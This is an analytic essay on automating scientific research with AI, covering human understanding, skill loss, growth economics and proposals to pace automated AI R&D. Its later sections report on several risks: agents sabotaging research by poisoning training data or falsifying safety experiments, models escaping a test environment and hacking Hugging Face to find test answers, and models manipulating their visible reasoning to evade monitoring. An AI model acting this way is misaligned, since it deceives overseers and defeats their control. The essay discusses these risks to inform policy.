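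This concession may be larger than it looks. The stakes in cancer research seem exceptional if any are, and heart disease and malaria would qualify too. A public that cared most about cures could vote to give AI most of medical research, and Heidari and Mohseni would have little ground for objecting as long as the other conditions were met. Their argument is much stronger for fields where people don't die waiting for results, such as pure mathematics or cosmology.

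### Trusting experts and trusting AI

Scientists already rely on things they don't understand. Biologists trust statisticians' analyses, and few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on. It isn't clear why relying on AI should be different.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a biologist trusts a statistician, somebody still understands the statistics. Colleagues can question that person, find a mistake and hold them responsible. Similarly, when researchers stopped doing calculations by hand, the people who wrote the software still knew how to do them. But AI can take over a task without leaving anybody who understands it, and it can also take over the checking that would have exposed its errors.

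This argument works against an AI that gives answers without reasons, like the oracle, but less well against one that explains its answers clearly. A mathematician can ask a language model about a step in a proof, then ask for a simpler explanation and an example, and may get a more patient reply than the proof's author would have given. Heidari and Mohseni allow for this, since they count understanding that people gain with AI's help. They also grant that proven reliability may be enough for knowledge. Their objection is therefore to a community that stops asking for explanations, and good AI teachers could make that less likely.

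Another objection is that people should choose research questions themselves, even if an AI knew perfectly what they value. Such an AI might choose better than today's funders, who seldom consult the people affected, but Heidari and Mohseni compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. People also work out what they value partly by arguing about it, so there may be no settled set of values for an AI to learn.

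The comparison is convincing for large public choices, such as how much to spend on cancer and how much on fusion power. It applies much less to whether a laboratory tests one protein or another next week, which the public doesn't vote on now. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can delegate many routine choices, welcome AI that proposes research agendas, and admit that present practice falls well short of their ideal. If authority comes from the people affected by research, the argument supports giving the public more say over what scientists study, but it doesn't show that professional scientists should keep the power they have.

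### Whether science needs autonomous AI

Mohammad Hosseini, who writes on research ethics, questions the benefits that Heidari and Mohseni concede. His *Does science need autonomous AI?* (2026) considers three arguments for systems that plan and carry out research by themselves: that they will improve health, save money and help with climate change. He replies that science improves health only when it follows human values, which people disagree about and cannot easily turn into rules for a machine. He says estimates of savings often leave out the cost of building the systems, supervising them and redoing work they get wrong. He also doubts that faster research will do much for climate change, because people already know what is causing it and what to do about it.

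Hosseini's point about climate change is a good one, at least where the obstacle is political. But it doesn't apply to acute myeloid leukaemia, where doctors lack good enough drugs. He also complains that autonomous tools produce large amounts of poor or irrelevant output that people have to sort through. He wrote that in June 2026, before that autumn's proofs. In mathematics, a computer can now separate correct proofs from faulty ones.

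Hosseini would rather have AI in the loop of human research, where it would check and strengthen what scientists do. Developers often promise the reverse, a "human in the loop" who supervises or approves what the AI does. Hosseini's arrangement would suit fields with too many unreliable results and too few people to check them. It would also give up any discovery that only AI could make, and he does not estimate how large that loss would be.

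### Who answers for a result

If a wrong published result harms a patient, somebody has to answer for it. Togelius argues in another post, *Making AI Political*, that an AI system cannot, because it "fears neither death nor taxes and cannot go to jail". Heidari and Mohseni add that AI systems have no reputation to lose and that the scientific community cannot punish them as it punishes members. They don't think this has to be permanent. Communities decide whom to admit and hold responsible, and they have changed their minds before.

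A professor can sign a proof without being able to follow it, so Heidari and Mohseni would also test authors' understanding through the oral examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers that universities and journals already use. They would care less about whether authors used AI than about whether they can defend the work without it.

They applied this standard to their own paper. According to their disclosure, Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's model Claude later suggested the wording of the definition of understanding and the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. Claude also drafted several passages from points she supplied. They consider this legitimate as long as they can defend every claim. Readers who think that finding the right words is a large part of thinking, especially in philosophy, may be less comfortable with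 it.

Companies can also answer for what their models produce, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three of its October manuscripts. But withdrawing a paper is much easier than defending one, and probably no one could have defended all 722 under questioning.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have gone furthest in turning these concerns into rules. Jarod Alper and 15 colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on June 2, 2026. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed it. The declaration had just over 130 signatures at publication, according to Gizmodo, and later had more than 2,600.

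Alper and his colleagues start from the purpose of a proof, which is to make a conclusion certain and to show people why it is true. They worry that AI will produce convincing but faulty arguments and use earlier work without credit, and that companies will announce results in press releases before anyone can assess them. They also fear that mathematicians will choose problems because AI can solve them, even when experts think other problems matter more.

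They ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to take sole responsibility for whether their papers are correct, and to give credit only to people. They don't ask anyone to stop using AI. They suggest that professional bodies could require a human description of the central arguments that automated tools find. They also ask mathematicians to consider whether their values are worth some delay in getting results.

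The declaration describes AI as it was in May 2026, and parts of it soon became outdated. Faulty arguments are a much smaller problem when a proof has been checked by computer, although someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. The declaration also advises governments not to "believe the hype". An official who took that as a reason to doubt AI's mathematical ability would have been badly wrong by September, when OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The concerns about credit, the choice of problems and lost understanding have become more pressing since then. The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is close to what Alper and his colleagues feared.

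### Who trains the next experts

All these proposals need people who can judge AI's work, and training them takes years. A doctoral student learns what a suspicious result looks like by cleaning data, repeating failed experiments and finding mistakes in code. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that much of scientific apprenticeship grows out of work that senior researchers delegate. This complicates any plan to give AI the routine work and leave frontier science to people, because people learn to do frontier science largely by doing the routine work.

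Employers may have little reason to preserve the entry-level work that trains people. In Ide's (2025) economic model, AI lets senior workers do more by themselves, and employers then automate more entry-level tasks than is good for society. Productivity rises at once, but younger workers miss the chance to pick up skills that nobody can fully write down, which can slow growth later. The same could plausibly happen in science, because a laboratory pays to train a student and much of the benefit goes to whoever employs that student next.

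Doctoral students have already begun to hand over some of their work to AI. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all American STEM dissertations from 2019 to 2026. They detected AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026 and in none filed before 2023. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Among graduates of the same programme in the same year, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. This doesn't show that AI harmed their training, because students who had already decided to leave academia may have cared less about writing the dissertation themselves.

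Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

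How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code, and their average scores were 65% or higher. In the other three, people left the coding or debugging to AI, and average scores were below 40%. These groups were small, and their members chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

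*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics students an ordinary chatbot and others an AI tutor that offered hints. The chatbot raised grades during practice by 48% but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without AI. The tutor also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

Experience may matter as well as design. In a three-month trial with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, AI improved their drafting. When they later worked without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The juniors were no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. If young scientists respond the same way, AI will make some of them experts sooner and leave others dependent on it.

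Telling students about the risk may not be enough. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports on a study in which people practicing chess could ask AI for help whenever they wanted. They told the researchers they knew relying on it too much would hurt their learning, but they used it anyway in difficult positions. They were still behind when the researchers tested them weeks later.

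Experts may also lose skills they already have, but the evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. In it, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months after, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients might explain the drop.

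A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, and after adjusting for differences between patients the researchers found no lasting change in either direction. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, too few to show much about them.

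None of these studies measures research judgement, which takes years to develop and isn't tested by any exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this gap is hard to fill because the experiments that can measure learning are small, and the much larger records of AI use don't show what anyone learned. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that beginners learn less when AI does the task for them but can avoid much of the loss when it gives hints or explanations.

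Heidari and Mohseni would have young researchers work without AI on the parts of research that build skill until their seniors judge them competent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that students repeat known experiments even when a model has already predicted the outcome, much as schools kept teaching arithmetic after the calculator arrived. Universities could also test students without AI, which would show who has the skill but not necessarily help anyone acquire it. Yao studied 10,419 competitive programmers and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Programmers who showed stronger signs generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao infers that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI practise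 for them.

Training of this kind would cost more than it does now. When a student's practice also produces data that the laboratory needs, the value of the data offsets part of the cost of training. Once AI can produce the same data more cheaply, the laboratory is paying for the practice alone, and it will probably take fewer students unless funders make up the difference.

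## The case that ordinary work matters more than research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value in ordinary work, meaning all paid work other than research. They think the economic stakes of who does the research are much lower than supporters and opponents of automated science assume. The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The newsletter publishes its authors' own views, which are not necessarily Epoch's.

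Erdil and Barnett are responding to people like Amodei and Hassabis, who expect AI to help humanity mainly through new discoveries. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that did only research and development (R&D), but did all of it, would be very valuable, and think it would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they expect that such a capable technology could also do most other work, which they think would be worth much more.

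### How growth accounting works

Their argument starts with where past growth came from. Economists estimate this with a method called growth accounting, which splits the growth in output per hour of work into three parts:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth in labour quality) + remainder

Suppose a bakery's output per hour rises by 3% in a year. Its equipment per hour of work rises by 4%, and equipment makes up 40% of its costs, so the extra equipment accounts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of the growth. The bakery also hires more experienced bakers, which raises the quality of its labour by 0.5%. Labour makes up the other 60% of costs, so this accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The remaining 1.1 points are total factor productivity (TFP), which could come from a better recipe, layout or manager, and also includes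 any errors in measuring the rest.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) does the same for American private businesses outside farming. The figures below are average percentage points a year from 1987 to 2024, and they don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 0.9 |
| – of which R&D that firms own | 0.1 |
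| More skilled and experienced workers | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9 |
| – of which R&D | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Erdil and Barnett used slightly older figures, in which output per hour grew by 1.9% a year and TFP by 0.8%. The Bureau credited R&D funded by private firms with 0.2 points of the TFP growth. For government R&D, Erdil and Barnett used the estimate in *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) of about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and government R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%. About half of the growth in output per hour came from additional capital, and they attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

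### Why research's share is probably larger

The 20% leaves out the benefits of private R&D to the firms that own the research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the 0.2 points for private R&D cover only the benefits that spill over to other firms. The benefits to the owners are the 0.1 points under capital in the table, and adding them raises R&D's share to about a quarter. The latest version of Fieldhouse and Mertens' paper, from December 2025, lowers government R&D's share of TFP growth to a fifth, but this hardly changes the total.

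The Bureau's figure also depends on an assumption about how well research pays. In an older note, *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018), the Bureau assumed a return of 30% a year on private R&D and 10% on public R&D. If the true return on private R&D were 60%, its contribution would be about twice as large. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the return on public research by tracking productivity after large changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War. Extra money for non-defence research raised productivity, mostly after 8 to 15 years, and they put the return at 140% to 210% a year. They found no clear effect from defence research. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, they argue that such high returns broadly agree with other evidence on private and total R&D.

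A more serious problem is that growth accounting doesn't show what would have happened without research. If the bakery buys a new kind of oven, the method credits most of the gain to capital, although nobody could have bought the oven before someone invented it. A business that had kept buying more 1987 computers would soon have run out of uses for them. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) explains that, in standard growth theory, income per person eventually stops growing if productivity does, however much firms invest. On that view, R&D's share of TFP growth is the better guide to the long run, and that share is half on Erdil and Barnett's own figures.

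Preliminary results in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) point the same way. They suggest that past TFP growth came largely from improvements in machines, which got better much faster than workers did. Some of those improvements came from formal research and some from factories learning by trial and error, so the finding doesn't show how much R&D contributed.

Erdil and Barnett anticipate the objection that they underestimate research, and reply that total factor productivity (TFP) differs between countries and decades for many reasons that have little to do with R&D. That is a good reason to doubt that R&D explains nearly all of TFP, but it doesn't justify the 20% estimate, which is probably close to the lowest defensible figure.

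### Gains that inventors don't keep

A firm that pays for a discovery usually keeps only part of its value, because customers get a better product, competitors copy it and later inventors build on it. Economists call the firm's own gain the private return and everyone's gain together the social return. Erdil and Barnett say that most of the economic contribution of R&D never reaches the firm that did it, and that AI companies will therefore earn more by selling systems that do office work than systems that do science.

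Jones and Summers show how large the social return could be. They imagine a country that stops all innovation for one year and then carries on as before. It saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit of each dollar spent on research is then

(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the rate at which people discount future income and x / y is the share of national income spent on research. For the United States, g is about 1.8% and x / y about 2.7%. With a discount rate of 5%, each dollar of research brings about $13 of benefits.

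That calculation is too generous because it assumes that R&D causes all growth. Jones and Summers also consider factors that each lower the return: discoveries take time to spread, using them often requires new equipment, and some growth comes from new businesses and practical experience. But if R&D caused only a fifth of growth, as Erdil and Barnett think, a dollar of R&D would still return about $2.70. Research can be an excellent investment even if it causes only a small share of growth, because countries spend so little on it.

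The gap between private and social returns therefore helps predict what companies will do, but it doesn't make research less valuable to society. If anything, it's a reason for governments to pay for research that companies neglect. They already fund basic research, as the Dallas Fed, a branch of the American central bank, points out, and they could also pay for AI to do it.

### What a research job involves

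Erdil and Barnett also think that research will be among the later jobs for AI to take over completely. Many people expect the opposite because they picture scientists spending their days reasoning, writing and calculating. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that only six, such as writing articles and applying for grants, could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

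They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way. Much of the work required either being physically present or using a computer in complicated ways. They conclude that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job would need to operate software and equipment, work with colleagues and keep track of a complex project for a long time. An AI with all those abilities could do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to have taken over many of those jobs by the time it can do all of a researcher's.

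This argument is persuasive about whole jobs, though the labels are only guesses. It is a much weaker guide to when research will speed up, because AI can speed up research without doing every task. People did the bench work for Robin, and Amodei's virtual biologist could direct human technicians. Erdil and Barnett themselves count proving theorems as abstract reasoning, and in 2026 AI settled famous mathematical problems well before it could replace most office workers or shop assistants. Mathematicians' other tasks, such as teaching, didn't prevent this.

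Companies also have reasons to automate research before easier work. Researchers are expensive, so replacing or assisting them saves more money. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a hundred bad ideas do little harm if someone tests them and finds one good one. And few laws require a person to do research. In October 2026, however, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI R&D, which is one of the easiest kinds of research to do entirely on computers.

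### What it would cost to leave science to people

If Erdil and Barnett are right, a society that used AI for ordinary work but kept research for people would lose less than most people think. Suppose AI doubled the contribution of every source of American productivity growth, so output per hour grew 4% a year instead of 2%. If only people did R&D and its contribution stayed at 0.4 percentage points, growth would be 3.6%. After 20 years, output per hour would be about 7% lower than if AI had done research too, but still 37% higher than without AI.

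The result depends heavily on research's share of growth. If R&D accounted for half of all growth, the loss after 20 years would be about 18%. The loss might also be smaller than either figure, because most R&D isn't frontier science. American businesses have spent about seven times as much on developing products as on basic research since the Second World War, according to Fieldhouse and Mertens. A rule that reserved only frontier science for people could leave much of that development to AI.

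Erdil and Barnett forecast where AI's economic value will come from. They expect AI to take over research eventually, but they think it will speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. They don't propose reserving frontier science for people. Someone who wants to do that can use their figures to argue that it would be affordable, but would have to find reasons for it elsewhere, such as in Heidari and Mohseni's case for human understanding.

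The gains from ordinary work are uncertain too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that AI will add 3% to 9% a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end, which would still be very fast by historical standards. Electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, 38 years after the first commercial power station opened. When one kind of work becomes cheap, the work that machines can't yet do also limits what the economy can produce. Farming once made up 90% of the economy, but since mechanisation it has shrunk to less than 1%.

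### When researchers are no longer scarce

Critics object that past growth is weak evidence about a world with millions of AI researchers. R&D may have contributed so little because good researchers were scarce. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, who can then do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI would remove those limits, so its effect on research could be much larger than anything in the historical figures.

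Erdil and Barnett's own estimates partly support this objection. They estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, while 1% more R&D raises it by about 0.12%. But they say the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so the AI workers needed to increase all labour by 1% could instead increase research labour by about 20%.

| AI labour supplied, compared with all human labour today | Gain in output if it does ordinary work | Gain in output if it does research |
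|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% |

The first AI workers would be worth nearly four times as much in research as in ordinary work. Only a very large AI workforce would do more good in ordinary work, because each additional researcher adds less than the one before. These calculations are rough because they treat research labour as all of R&D, although researchers also need laboratories and equipment, and assume the same percentages hold for enormous increases. Erdil and Barnett mention that a more generous view, in which R&D drives all TFP growth, would raise the 0.12% to about 0.3%. Research would then be the better use even of the larger workforce.

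They answer that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and that earlier tools that saved scientists work, such as better software, brought only modest gains. Later work at Epoch AI adds another limit. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a page that collects the group's work, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated AI researchers could make progress only as fast as they could divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

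### What output leaves out

Another objection is that economic output is a poor measure of what a cure is worth. A retired woman who recovers from cancer may produce nothing that anyone sells, but she and her family would give a great deal for the extra years. A cheap pill that replaces months of hospital treatment may reduce spending on health care. Jones and Summers say their estimate may be too low partly because the usual figures for income per person don't properly count longer and healthier lives. The Bureau's older note similarly assumes a low return on public R&D on the grounds that measures of growth miss some public research, such as the work of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

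Trammell goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), arguing that gross domestic product (GDP) can mislead people comparing possible futures, even if statisticians put a price on health. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. People have as much food as before and can now enjoy music too, but the supply of music grows by only 1% a year. As people spend a larger share of their money on music, GDP growth falls towards 1%, although everyone is better off.

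A new treatment could likewise make life much better while adding little to measured growth, because people would spend more on something whose supply grows slowly. Trammell accepts that GDP is useful for comparing rich and poor countries today, but he thinks it is least reliable for comparing technology paths. Choosing between a future in which AI does research and one in which it doesn't requires that kind of comparison. A 7% loss in output could therefore be a much larger loss in human welfare, even if Erdil and Barnett are right about economic value.

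### A bigger economy or better research

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the small size of the world economy holds medicine back more than a lack of medical research does. Nobody could have built a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner in 1925, they say, however much they spent on medical research. The scanner needed sensitive radio electronics, affordable computers and a supply of liquid helium to cool its magnets, all of which other industries developed. Similarly, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but few patients benefited until wartime investment in the 1940s made mass production possible.

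These examples show that medical research alone is often not enough, but they don't show that research in general matters less than ordinary work. MRI scanners use nuclear magnetic resonance, which nobody knew about in 1925 and physicists first observed in 1938. Electronics and computers also needed a great deal of research. Penicillin needed more research too, not only factories. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues didn't purify enough of it to show that it could cure infections in animals until around 1940. An AI scientist might have seen its promise ten years earlier.

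Barnett and colleagues wrote the piece for their own company, Mechanize, which helps automate software engineering. They have a commercial interest in the view that automating ordinary work is the best way to cure disease, and the piece ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a LessWrong post by an engineer who builds AI systems, uses the MRI scanner to support nearly the opposite conclusion. Scanners often cost over a million dollars, and the engineer attributes much of that to skilled work spread over few machines. If so, better design and engineering could make scanners much cheaper without a much larger economy. The engineer is not an economist and doesn't trust the exact cost breakdown, which came from an AI model. But the example shows that the two sides of the argument are hard to separate, because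 designing a cheaper scanner is R&D and building the factory for it is ordinary work.

Countries may also have less need to choose between using AI for research and using it for ordinary work. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, or billions of copies of smaller, more efficient ones. With that many agents, a country could assign a few million to research with little effect on other work. Keeping AI out of science would then free very little AI labour for ordinary work, so the lost discoveries would be an almost pure economic loss.

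## The case for holding back only the automation of AI research

A society could avoid most of that loss if companies or governments limited only the automation of AI R&D. AI would continue to design drugs, prove theorems and do office work. Supporters of these limits can share Amodei's hopes for medicine and accept Erdil and Barnett's figures. They worry that AI models might start to improve faster than anyone can test them or prepare for what they can do.

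### Three dangers

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that works on innovation policy, published a plan for pacing AI development. The plan describes three dangers, all of which would be worse if automated research made AI improve much faster than it does now.

One concern is that automating AI research would produce dangerous abilities before the defences against them are ready. AI models can already design viral genomes that work, and they outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Biological attackers mostly lack knowledge, which a better model can supply at once. Defenders need factories, stockpiles and air-cleaning equipment, which take years to build. Attackers have less of an advantage in software, because a company can use a new model to find and fix flaws before releasing the model.

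Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that automating AI research could also weaken human oversight, even if AI improved no faster than before. Agents that did most of a company's research would have many chances to sabotage it if they had picked up unintended goals. They could slip harmful material into the next model's training data, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour in a model they were grading.

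Companies already have trouble overseeing their models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The incident is limited evidence about automated AI R&D because the models weren't building a successor, but a company that missed a break-in would probably also miss a subtly falsified experiment.

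OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

The institute also fears that one company could gain too much power. In a shorter version of the plan, Fist and Khan, two of the institute's staff, write that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI improved much faster, a few months' head start could give a company a huge advantage in hacking, persuasion or business. The institute calls this speculative. Its historical examples, such as the Dutch East India Company's violent seizure of the nutmeg trade, show that companies have abused great power, but they don't show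 that a lead in AI would give a company that much power.

### What the companies and their staff asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Anthropic thinks AI R&D is heading towards a stage where AI does most of the work and people still choose the direction. Full recursive self-improvement might follow, and small faults in the models' behaviour could then grow from one generation to the next. Anthropic is more worried about these two prospects than about a stall in progress, because they would leave far less time to prepare.

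Anthropic set demanding conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause, but says a company that stopped alone would mainly change who was in the lead. Nobody can yet meet these conditions, so the commitment doesn't require Anthropic to do anything for now.

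A public letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28. By August more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

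The signatories were senior but few. They made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count by Andrew Trask that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, so they probably include many people who don't do research.

The signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. In a comment reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, his colleague Dean Ball wrote that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. So although the letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, it is only weak evidence that they would support any particular limit.

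Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, found the letter too mild. He objected to its opening, which says that AI could create a much better future but isn't guaranteed to. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising how it might improve commutes.

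### Thresholds and a change of work

The signatories left the details to others, and the Institute for Progress has tried to supply them. Under its plan, analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work. Some could go to wider use of AI, such as running existing models for more customers and building specialised tools like AlphaFold. The rest could go to safety work, either making models easier to control or protecting society, for example by fixing software flaws or detecting new diseases early.

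A company with 100,000 chips might use 60,000 to develop models and 40,000 to serve customers. After crossing a threshold, it might move 30,000 chips from development to drug discovery, hospital services and safety tests. It would keep improving its models, but with half the computing power. A change like this could free a lot of capacity, because leading companies now use more computing power to develop models than to serve the public.

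The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would write the guidelines with advice from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to keep companies in business while they move resources. Officials would consider ordering a move if a threshold were crossed, but they wouldn't have to order one. The institute does not argue that automation already justifies using the plan.

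The biggest gap is that the institute proposes no thresholds. Clymer and colleagues offer two, and both show how hard thresholds are to choose. A company reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Some companies may already have reached it. In a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. If that were right, giving up AI would cut their output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff would cut it by roughly half. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but anything above a doubling would still make giving up AI the larger loss.

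A government that used this threshold might have to act at once against companies whose research was not yet obviously dangerous. Clymer and colleagues meant the threshold as a deadline for safeguards. By then, they say, developers should understand every safety-critical detail of how they train and test their models and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power.

Their second threshold is closer to the danger. A company reaches it when its agents could, within about a year and with little human help, develop AI able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By then, the company should tell its government promptly about new catastrophic risks and be able to stop anyone, including its own agents, from stealing its models. But a company may not be able to tell it has crossed this threshold until its agents have made much of the progress toward such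 AI.

### Why innovation might not slow down

The institute's authors argue that pacing need not slow innovation overall, partly because it would apply only to extremely fast progress. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, the hacking ability of leading models jumped. The authors imagine similar jumps every week or even every day. Preventing jumps that frequent would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today.

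They also point out that the chips and staff would still do useful work. If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value lies in ordinary work, the economy might even gain in the short run. This argument is weaker for frontier science, which often benefits from the newest model. More copies of an older model might not have solved Navier–Stokes, for example. Some discoveries would probably come later under pacing, even though AI would be free to work on them.

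For now, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures. It wants measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, and are worth having even if the danger never appears. They should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating powers that somebody is likely to misuse. Examples include giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, requiring companies to report incidents with models they use only internally, and paying for research on how to verify what a data centre is doing.

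One group of measures is meant to extend America's lead over China, and a reader of Fist and Khan's version asked how that fits with turning away from ever more capable models. The full plan partly answers this. Most of the extra lead would come from slowing China down, through tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines and better protection against copying and theft. American companies could then spend more time on safety. But these measures would antagonise China's government, whose cooperation an international agreement would need most.

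### Stricter limits

Other proposals would restrict AI in every science. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it acts independently, can do many kinds of work, and is very capable. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls tools, although those with two would need careful management. AlphaFold, for example, is capable but narrow, while Bengio's Scientist AI would be capable and general but would only answer questions.

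Aguirre would enforce this mainly by limiting computing power. No model could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total or run at more than 10^20 operations a second, though governments could adjust both limits. No model had reached the limit on total operations when he wrote in March 2025, but the largest models today probably have. Companies that built systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The most capable systems would also need a licence, which developers could get only by showing that they could control the system.

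This would change how people do science much more than the institute's plan would. The 10,000 agents that solved Navier–Stokes were capable and largely autonomous, and they ran on a general model, so Aguirre's rules would probably have barred them. The institute would object to them only if they worked on AI itself. In *Engineering the future*, an online chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says that "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" He would give physicists and biologists better tools instead, and he admits that cures would take longer this way.

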